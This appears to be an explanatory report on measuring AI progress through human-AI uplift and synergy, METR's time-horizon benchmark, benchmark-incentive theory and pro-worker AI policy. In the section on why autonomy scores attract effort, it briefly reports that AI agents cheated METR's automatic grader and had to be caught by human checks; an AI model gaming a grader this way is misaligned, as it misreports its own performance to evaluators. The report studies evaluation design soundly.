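# Institutional levers for adopting assistive-AI progress metrics

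## What assistive metrics measure and how a measure steers an industry

Assistive metrics score what a person or group achieves when using an AI system. A hospital might count the tumours its radiologists find with a scan-reading program, or a software firm the faults its engineers repair with a coding assistant. Most published measures of AI progress are autonomy benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, from exam questions to long programming jobs, that an AI system completes without human help, with a rule for marking the results. One example is the time horizon, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a system to complete it at a stated success rate. The broader term "standalone test" covers any test of a system by itself, whether or not anyone uses it to track progress.

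Developers compete on published scores and customers consult them, so the choice of what to score influences the industry. But tests with people are slow and expensive, and a firm that pays for one cannot compare its result with its rivals' unless they pay for tests too. Outside institutions might change this, because each controls something developers want and could make it depend on how well people perform with the product. These institutions include government buyers, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models), research funders, prize organisers and standards bodies.

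### Uplift and synergy

The arithmetic needs three averages on the same tasks. Call H the score of people working without the system, A the score of the system alone, and T the score of people working with it. Then:

Uplift = T − H

Synergy = T − max(H, A)

where max(H, A) is the larger of the two solo scores. Uplift compares people who have the system with comparable people who lack it. Synergy sets a harder standard, since person and system together must beat whichever of them does better alone. If people outperform the system, the two numbers are equal. If the system outperforms people, synergy is smaller than uplift by exactly A − H, and it turns negative as soon as T falls below A.

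This can change a ranking, as in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Clerks in a benefits office check 100 claims for errors, first unaided and then with one of two systems. Each figure is the number of claims judged correctly.

| | People alone (H) | System alone (A) | People with system (T) | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 85 | 75 | +15 | −10 |
| System B | 60 | 70 | 80 | +20 | +10 |

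System A scores 15 points higher than System B on the standalone test, but System B helps the clerks more. Perhaps A presents its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones, so clerks overrule some of its correct answers, while B flags its less certain claims. System A still has positive uplift, because clerks do better with it than without it. Its synergy is negative, because clerks using A do worse than A does alone.

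This example also shows a limit of assistive metrics. Clerks with System B get 80 claims right, while System A gets 85 running unattended. An office that cares only about the count, and may lawfully do without the clerks, should buy System A. Uplift is the right measure where a person has to stay involved. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, give legal, ethical and safety reasons for keeping a person involved. They add that averages can hide rare but very expensive errors, which a person may catch even when the system is more accurate overall.

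### What experiments with people have found

The same paper is the standard reference on how often synergy occurs. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported all three averages. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. This puts accuracy in reading images and quality of written text on one scale. Average uplift was +0.64, a medium to large effect, and average synergy was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. AI helped people, but in the typical experiment either the person or the system alone would have done better than the two together.

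Within that average, synergy was positive (+0.46) where people alone were better than the AI and negative (−0.54) where the AI alone was better. Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options showed losses (−0.27). Tasks that involved creating something showed gains (+0.19), though with only 34 effect sizes that figure is not distinguishable from zero. A single research group tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, an uplift of 14 points and a synergy of −4. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, an uplift and a synergy of 9 points each. The review task had the larger uplift, even though people and the AI together did worse on it than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a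 task are also good at knowing when to distrust advice about it.

These results are now historical, since most of the systems tested sorted or predicted things rather than generating text or code. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks. The same three researchers have since repeated the review for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which appeared in the earlier review. Uplift was +0.53 and synergy was −0.35. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, with only small human audits, so single entries may be wrong. Still, the two reviews agree on the signs despite using different methods and different studies. The newer review also found more uplift and more synergy where the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, which was rare in the older experiments. This is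 an association, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A more basic gap is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included the AI working alone. Research on generative AI mostly measures uplift, and in the great majority of it nobody can tell whether the person added anything to what the AI could do by itself.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, criticize the design of the experiments behind the 2024 review. Across its 74 papers, the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy leaned positive when people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice (+0.30, though the interval includes zero),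 and was clearly negative when they received explanations without feedback (−0.31). No study varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison is a correlation, but it suggests that a rating based on people's first hour with a product could misjudge one that they learn to use well.

Uplift scores also depend on who takes the test. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports a study by Riedl and Weidmann which found that people's ability to solve problems alone and their ability to solve them with AI are statistically distinct traits. Recruiting participants of equal expertise is therefore not enough to make two uplift scores comparable. The unaided baseline is also shifting, because engineers who have used coding assistants for two years no longer work as they did before. One response, called *Cyborg evals*, is to drop the unaided group and compare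 people using the current model with people using the next one. A buyer could use the result to decide whether to upgrade, but not to judge whether either model is better than none.

### Tests with a person in them

The best-known proposal for assistive metrics comes from Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University. Their paper *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025) calls for "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI solve tasks jointly. In the simplest version, as they describe it for lay readers, many people do a writing or coding task with different models and the researchers compare the outcomes. Brynjolfsson, an economist, had already questioned the field's attachment to human imitation. *The Turing Trap* (2022) traced that attachment to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if its answers are mistaken for a person's.

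Their main argument is that researchers improve what they measure, so a field that measures performance on human tasks will produce replacements for humans, even where nobody particularly wanted them. They also argue that qualities such as helpfulness and interpretability (how well a user can understand why a system gave its answer) are hard to observe until a user tries to rely on the system. Tests with people can also be harder and more realistic than exam-style benchmarks, many of which no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

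The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* sets out what such a test has to specify: who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result, including limits on time and computation. It summarises performance as a production function, borrowed from economics:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here Y is performance on the task, i is the model, K is the computation budget and L is minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the performance of people alone, setting L to zero gives that of the AI alone, and the formulas for uplift and synergy follow. The function also gives the gain from one more minute of human time (∂fᵢ/∂L), which those formulas leave out. Where that gain is close to zero, the person contributes little. There may also be no single ranking of products. One model might come first when an expert can give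 it an hour and third when a busy clerk can give it five minutes, so whoever publishes a centaur score has to choose the budgets and defend the choice. The lab says its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar recommendation and are more specific about cost. They propose three tiers of evaluation. Standalone benchmarks screen every model for basic capability, since they are fast and cheap. Surrogate measures come next, replacing the costly human study with something quicker, such as a simulated user, so that developers can try out designs. Tests with real participants come last, for systems close to deployment or for setting a baseline in a new field.

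Kulveit and colleagues keep standalone tests because it also matters what a system does by itself. Their example is the driverless car. Its performance depends on people throughout, since it shares the road with human drivers, operators watch over the fleet, and a driver may have to take over. It still needs thorough testing by itself before it goes on the road. But they object that AI researchers often treat standalone performance as the only thing worth measuring. They cite work by Gagan Bansal and others showing that people can work less well with the most accurate model than with a less accurate one, because they find it harder to predict when the more accurate model will fail.

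The savings will come from the middle tier, but I expect trouble if a purchasing office treats that tier as conclusive.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real people, and would use them only for screening. In *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), an assistant model writes guidance for a weaker "worker" model, which stands in for the user and produces the work, and a panel of language models judges the result. On five of seven tasks drawn from real jobs, the model that did best alone did not lead as an assistant. On three tasks, the worker did better unaided than with any assistant's guidance. The reversal in the invented example above therefore occurs with actual models, but neither the worker nor the judges were people, and the ranking for human users could be different.

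### CentaurEval, a benchmark that exists

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) went further in *CentaurEval* and recruited programmers. Their benchmark has 45 problem templates in software engineering, machine learning and data science, at three levels of difficulty. The problems combine features that are hard for a coding agent, such as vague requirements, diagrams and undocumented old code, with repetitive work that a person could hardly finish in the hour allowed. They kept a template only if a baseline model solved no more than 5% of its trial versions and no leading model solved more than 10%.

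The 45 participants each did four tasks, two unaided and two with GitHub's Copilot assistant. Copilot also worked through 450 fixed versions of the tasks without the participants, once entirely alone and once with a researcher who stepped in only for procedural failures such as a stalled run.

| Condition | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| AI with procedural help only | 2.89% |
| People alone | 18.89% |
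| People with AI | 31.11% |

Uplift is 12.2 percentage points, and synergy is the same because people alone did better than the AI alone. The assistant helped most on the hard problems, where the pass rate rose from 6.7% to 23.3%. Overall, people passed 28 of 90 attempts with the assistant and 17 of 90 without it. The difference is statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 22.5% to 41.3% for people with AI.

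The score for AI alone is near zero partly because the filter removed every task the models could solve. CentaurEval shows that there are tasks on which people and AI need each other, but not how common they are. The models date from July 2025, and the participants were students and recent graduates. Luo and colleagues say that a task needing human guidance today may not need it later. The human trials used one assistant with one baseline model, so an institution comparing products can't use them to rank assistants by uplift. The part of CentaurEval that anyone can rerun cheaply is the set of 450 tasks for AI alone, and a developer who trains against those tasks is using an assistive benchmark as an autonomy benchmark. Luo and colleagues hope their work will help in building fully autonomous coding agents.

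### How a score moves effort

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models this sort of drift by treating a benchmark as a contract between a designer, who decides how much each test item counts, and a lab, which decides where to spend its effort. The lab adds effort until the gain in score no longer justifies more. An item with no weight improves only when work on another item happens to help it. Helping users is such an item if no published score includes users.

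The designer's best choice is not simply to weight items by their social value. For a single item, the optimal weight is:

v = w × x / (x + r·s)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how readily effort improves it, r is the lab's aversion to risk and s is the noise in the measurement. Take x and r as 1. With noise of 0.25 the item should carry 80% of its social value, and with noise of 1 only 50%. A lab that dislikes risk has less reason to invest in a score that may not reflect its work, so a noisy score is a costly way of motivating it. Applied to tests with people, this is uncomfortable. Participants differ in skill, effort and experience, and a study of a few dozen of them will be noisier than an automatic test with thousands of questions. An assistive metric may measure the more valuable thing and still deserve less weight, until somebody pays for a larger sample.

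Haupt and colleagues also compared a widely used collection of question-answering benchmarks with a survey of 1,500 workers. By their estimate, only 6% of the collection's weight went to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an aid, and more than a quarter went to activities where they wanted little or no AI. A language model matched the questions to activities, and workers' wishes are only one part of social value, so the percentages are rough.

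Their theory assumes that the lab wants a high score. For autonomy benchmarks, much of the motive comes from the market, since a system that finishes a job alone can save its buyer a wage. An assistive score needs a lever, which is something an institution controls that can attach a consequence to the score. A government buyer can write a minimum score into a contract. An AI safety institute can publish the results of its own tests, including trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous work. A research funder can tie a grant, or its renewal, to how well people perform with the resulting tool. A prize organiser can write rules that require a human on the team, or forbid one. A standards body can define the test that a certificate depends on.

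### Questions to put to each case

Institutions have used levers like these before, with mixed results, and the same few questions help explain why the results differed. The first is what happens to a firm that scores badly. A firm will redesign a product to avoid losing a contract, but not to avoid a low score on a web page that nobody reads.

A developer that pays for the measurement can choose the participants, the tasks and when to publish. A public body that pays has less reason to flatter the product, but it may run out of money after one round, and AI models change faster than most public budgets. There is some sign of selective publication even among academics. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that the literature probably over-represented experiments in which AI helped people, though they found no such bias for synergy.

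Uplift scores are comparable between products only if the trials use the same tasks, the same time limits and users drawn from the same pool, preferably at random. If two companies each report "30% faster" from their own trials, a buyer has almost no basis for comparing their products.

How a firm could game the score depends on the formula. Uplift is a difference, so a firm can raise it by weakening the baseline, for instance by recruiting novices or taking away software that the unaided group would normally use. It can also coach its own users, if the rules let it bring them. Synergy is harder to inflate this way because the formula includes the system's solo score, but a firm could lower that score by setting the system up poorly for the solo test. Choosing tasks that the AI fails alone also lowers the solo score, even when the designers have honest reasons for the choice.

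A firm can raise its score by improving the assistant, for example by having it show users where it is uncertain. It can also raise its score without improving the product customers receive, by writing a new manual, narrowing the claim on the box and building a version for the test. The score alone does not distinguish these cases. Testing the product as sold, with new users and new tasks, might show whether it has improved.

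## How the time-horizon measure spread without a mandate

The time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), became a standard way to describe AI progress although no government required anyone to report it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant for real work. The time horizon is an autonomy benchmark, and any assistive metric will have to compete with it for developers' attention.

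### From task results to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check. METR explained why it used task length in its announcement of the measure, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). AI agents, which work through a task in many steps by themselves, seemed to fail more because they could not string enough steps together than because they lacked the skill for any single step. The time human experts needed for a task also predicted well whether a model would succeed.

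METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the calculation. METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so that successes of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task, generally with the same instructions and tools that the people had, and fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

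P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which that probability is 0.8, or h / 2^(1.39/b). If b is 0.6, a value invented for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the system.

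A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The 50% success rate doesn't apply evenly to every task of the stated length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer.

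### The trend and the latest values

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew roughly threefold a year. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put growth at about tenfold a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had already estimated a shorter doubling time, about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

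| Model | METR's estimate appeared | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR had already conceded in its notes on the January 2026 revision that the newest models could do all but a few of the tasks, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

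In November METR introduced longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report whose full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The last row of the table comes from that update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. Most of the completion times for humans on the new tasks are estimates, so it would be unwise to read much into the exact ratio between the last row and the others.

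The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizon values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the times were unusually fast or slow. Equal multiples also need not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

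### Who took it up

Forecasters now use the time horizon as a unit. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. By 5 March Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. By November the estimate for GPT-6 Astra was near the top of that range. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, wrote in 2025 that the measure introduced many people to the case that AI would matter a great deal.

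The press then took up the measure. In February 2026, Coast FM told a general audience in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that the tech world sometimes seemed to wait eagerly for updates to one graph. By April, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, was calling it the most famous chart in AI and asking whether it would soon be obsolete. The research group Epoch AI includes the figures on its benchmark pages, in *METR Time Horizons*, and the UK AI Security Institute has estimated time horizons for cyber tasks.

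Developers have begun to report their own results in task lengths. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its own staff assigned than on METR's original ones. Google published data on internal use in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon (a model card, or system card, is the document a developer issues about a new model). The investor Ramez Naam, a sceptic, also used task lengths when he compared both companies' data with METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He found that at 80% success, extrapolations from METR's data gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure of about 16 minutes and 41 times as long as Google's of about nine minutes. These ratios don't measure an error in METR's work, because they compare different kinds of tasks and one side is an extrapolation, but they do show why a buyer should not read the chart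 as a forecast of savings.

Other autonomy benchmarks get similar prominence. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Models with high scores like these can still do poorly on ordinary office work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

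### Why autonomy scores attract effort

Automatic grading makes a test easier to repeat. METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure a model, and says they should take about a day in theory. Broken infrastructure and human checks for agents that cheated the grader stretch this to a week or two. But METR has already paid for the human timings and can reuse them for every later model. It added about twenty models to its chart between March 2025 and May 2026. By contrast, *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, for which expert freelancers write between 5 and 20 criteria per job and then grade every submission by hand. Each new model therefore adds labour costs. Even so, the benchmark mostly tests what AI delivers and does not measure what its users gain.

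If software can grade a task, developers can also use that task to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. Every attempt needs a grade, and software can easily grade millions. When Epoch AI examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated, the three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer. In the November update, models lagged on tasks that software could not easily verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were few such tasks, and the best model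 had improved on the evaluation-design task within a year, so these results don't show that models have reached a limit.

Assistive metrics are at a serious disadvantage because testing whether someone understood advice requires a human participant, while an automatic check can confirm that a program runs.

The commercial motive is saved labour. In its announcement, OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as something to delegate tasks to, such as filling in forms, updating customer records and testing software. This shows what OpenAI thinks its customers want, though their contracts would be stronger evidence. The time horizon suits this sales pitch because it is measured in human working time, which a manager can multiply by a wage. METR warns against this calculation because an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate an eight-hour day. Most jobs require knowledge of the workplace, dealings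 with other people and results that no program can score.

Finally, the time horizon is a single number, which makes it easy to compare. Cotra considers it the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive, and readers can see that five hours is more than two without knowing anything about the tasks. An uplift score has no such natural unit and means little without the details of the trial behind it. The drawback of the time horizon's simplicity is that the public has often misread the chart, as MIT Technology Review noted in the account that Newsroom America summarises.

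### How the weights in a score direct effort

In May 2026, Haupt and colleagues formalized these pressures by modeling a benchmark as a contract. They adapted Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's economic theory of employment contracts, in which a principal cannot control an agent's effort and can only reward results that measure it imperfectly. In their model, the principal is the benchmark's designer and the agent is the lab. The lab divides its effort among activities such as pretraining, fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, each of which costs money and may improve several items at once.

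Haupt and colleagues collect these effects in a table of numbers, M. Its entries record how much each item gains when the lab responds to a weight on that item or on another. If v is the list of weights, the lab's best response produces an average performance of M × v. The weights that serve society best are:

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w

This extends the single-item formula to many items. The list w holds their social values (welfare), M replaces x (improvability), Σ replaces s (variance), and r is still the lab's aversion to risk.

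With more than one item, the spillovers between them matter. In an example with invented numbers, a standalone test and a test with people each have a social value of 1 and an improvability of 1. The value of r is 1, and the noise is 0.1 for the standalone test and 1 for the test with people.

| Spillover between the items | Assistive gain if only the standalone test counts | Best weight on the standalone test | Best weight on the assistive test |
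|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

If the spillover is +0.5, the standalone test should get more weight than its own social value warrants, because it also rewards better assistance precisely. If the spillover is −0.5, pursuing a benchmark that ignores users makes the product worse for them. The time-horizon measure gives no weight to users, and nobody has measured well how much a developer's pursuit of it helps or harms them. In the CentaurBench results, the best solo model was usually not the best assistant, which suggests that the spillover is incomplete but doesn't show whether it is positive or negative.

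Haupt and colleagues estimated welfare, improvability and variance separately for their collection of question-answering tests. They based the welfare estimates on the survey of workers, and every mathematics question in their sample scored below at least one general-knowledge question. They acknowledge that this criterion omits scientific users and long-run innovation. The omission matters most for mathematics, because AI has now helped to solve long-standing open problems there.

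Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve half of the questions, reinforcement learning was cheapest for a third, and pretraining for 14%. The questions in the pretraining group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those in the fine-tuning group. A benchmark that counts every question equally therefore gives a lab an incentive to work on the cheap ones, whatever their value. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, was about three times as noisy as the exam-style test MMLU after adjustment for difficulty. These estimates come from models far smaller than any leading system and may not apply to larger ones.

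The model assumes that the lab takes the benchmark as given, which matters for institutions because real labs choose which tests to enter and which results to disclose. METR partly removes that choice by publishing any estimate it has confidence in once an AI model is public, whether or not the developer likes the result. But it has limited staff, and in May 2026 its chart still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

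### Whether scores lead demand or follow it

Even if all this is true, it may matter little. Perhaps developers build autonomous systems because customers will pay for them, and the benchmarks merely record the outcome. The dates favour this view, because METR's trend starts with models from 2019, six years before anyone had published a time horizon, and the doubling time had already shortened in 2024. The wish to do well on METR's chart therefore cannot at first have made agents better at long tasks. METR also did not design the measure to sell anything, since it gives priority to tests that help to assess the risks of autonomous AI. Older coding benchmarks might have had some influence, but the expense of hiring programmers already gave firms a reason to automate coding.

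On the other side, Haupt and colleagues cite studies of schools, hospitals and police forces in which people shifted their effort towards whatever a single index measured. They also cite evidence that AI labs disclose results selectively and tune prompts to raise their scores. That shows labs care about scores for their own sake, though a lab can make its results look better without changing its research plans.

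A fair test of whether published scores influence where developers put their effort would need pairs of skills that customers value equally and that software can check equally well. An evaluator could pick one skill from each pair at random, publish scores for it, and measure the other privately. If the published skills improved faster on fresh tasks over the next year, that would show the scores were directing effort, whereas if both improved at the same rate, demand would be the better explanation. Developers' internal budgets would also help, especially if they showed a team moving to a new problem after a benchmark appeared. Tracking results on METR's new judgment tasks would not be enough, because the labs already want models that can carry out AI research.

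I think demand set the general direction and scores influence the details. If so, merely publishing an assistive metric will change little. Whether the market undersupplies assistance is a question for the economics of pro-worker AI.

### METR's trials with working developers

METR has also measured uplift. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers brought 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

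Claude 3.7 Sonnet was on METR's time-horizon chart that same spring, continuing its upward trend. The two findings are compatible because the chart used self-contained, automatically graded tasks and people new to the code, while the trial used large, mature projects and people who knew them well. But someone who saw only the chart would have guessed wrong about the trial, as the programmers did.

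The result is now out of date, and METR has struggled to replace it. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but its *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal. In February 2026, METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers returning from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for new recruits, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. The main problem was that many programmers would no longer work without AI, even for a study (Bowley, *METR's developer productivity research*, 2026). Those who expected the largest gains were probably the most likely to stay away or withhold tasks, which would make the estimates too low. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up more by early 2026, but that the trial offered only very weak evidence of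 how much (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

METR could write longer tasks when its autonomy benchmark ran out of hard ones, but money may not fix the uplift trial's shortage of people willing to work without AI as the baseline. METR has turned to other methods, including the automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts described in its February 2026 progress report. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Looking back, they estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first uplift trial was recording a slowdown among other programmers. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

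## The proposal for pro-worker AI and its critics

The best-known economic argument that the market undersupplies assistive tools comes from three MIT economists, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson. Their paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for public policy to push AI towards tools that raise the value of workers' skills. Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three claims: that institutions can steer the direction of AI, that officials can tell which direction is better for workers, and that they could tell this from an assistive metric. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the other two.

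### What makes a tool pro-worker

Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". A tool must therefore both let people do more and raise the market value of what they know. Expertise has a high market value only if somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both work to prevent collisions, but guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, largely because almost any able-bodied adult can learn a guard's job in one to three days.

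The paper sorts technologies into five types, mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Type | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | No |
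| Creating new tasks | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Yes |
| Levelling expertise | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Ambiguous |

The cable stripper's effect on electricians' earnings is ambiguous because faster work lowers the price of an installation. If the price falls by more than output rises, electricians earn less. Fibre optics did not have this problem because they created work that nobody had done before.

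Three imaginary products for aircraft mechanics show how demanding the definition is. An "Automator" directs the repair so closely that someone without training can do it. An "Assistant" suggests tests to a trained mechanic, handles the paperwork and provides practice cases. "Liftoff" retrains mechanics for spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut. Only Liftoff is unequivocally pro-worker. The Assistant comes close, but it also lets novices compete with experienced mechanics.

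In an uplift trial with untrained recruits, the Automator would probably show the largest gain, since the recruits could hardly repair an aircraft without it. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it the worst of the three for mechanics because it makes their training worthless. A tool can therefore produce high uplift and still be bad for workers.

### Why firms and developers might underinvest

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that managers may prefer automation because it weakens their workers' bargaining position, even though pro-worker tools make their users more productive and so should appeal to a profit-seeking firm. The argument concerns rents, economists' term for pay above what a worker could get elsewhere.

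Suppose a skilled team produces goods worth $100 and receives $60 in wages, leaving $40 for the owners. If the firm automated the process and hired easily replaced staff, it would produce goods worth $90 and pay $45 in wages. The owners would gain $5, but total output would fall by $10. The paper cites research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggesting that firms do aim automation at tasks with high rents.

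Developers build what those firms will buy. Large developers already know how to sell automation to corporate customers, and start-ups build on their platforms or hope to sell to them. Pro-worker tools may take years to develop and require users to learn new habits. The field's ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper describes as machines that exceed all human capabilities, also draws effort away from tools for particular trades. Speakers at a panel covered by MIT Sloan added that general-purpose models lack the specialised data and reliability that electricians or teachers need.

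There is little evidence that underinvestment is happening. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist and call their own view an "informal assessment". In the Hamilton Project version of their abstract, they write that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment", but in the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, they write that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

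The economist Joshua Gans, who published a critique within weeks, thinks the paper never properly identifies what the market fails to price. With fossil fuels, economists could point to the harm from pollution. The rent argument supplies a candidate, since a firm can profit by imposing a larger loss on its workers. But nobody has measured how much of current AI investment this explains, and it would justify action on taxes or bargaining power more directly than a government programme to buy better software for schools.

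### Purchasing, grants and prizes

Five of the paper's nine policy directions concern wider market rules: taxes on labour and software, antitrust enforcement, worker voice, ownership of expertise, and occupational licensing. The other four involve public money or the knowledge needed to spend it well.

Health care and education come first because the government already pays for so much of both.

| Spending in the United States | Public share or amount |
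|---|---|
| Health care, $4.9 trillion in 2023 | 43%, or $2.1 trillion, through government insurance |
| Primary and secondary schools | 92% |
| Colleges and universities | 39% |
| Federal AI research, 2022 to 2024 | Close to $3 billion a year |

Acemoglu and colleagues call the public "the majority stakeholder" in both education and health care, but their own figures support this only for schools, not for universities or health care. A 43% share is still large enough to matter to suppliers. They suggest that federal and state governments set goals for how AI should support teachers and clinicians, then buy tools that serve those goals. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, could also pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. They class that kind of tool as expertise-levelling and note that doctors may lose out.

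To do any of this, governments would need staff who understand AI, so the paper proposes a federal advisory division to help other agencies. It cites federal subsidies for electronic health records and for school internet connections as precedents. Both show that public money can spread a technology quickly, but getting firms to design a better one is harder.

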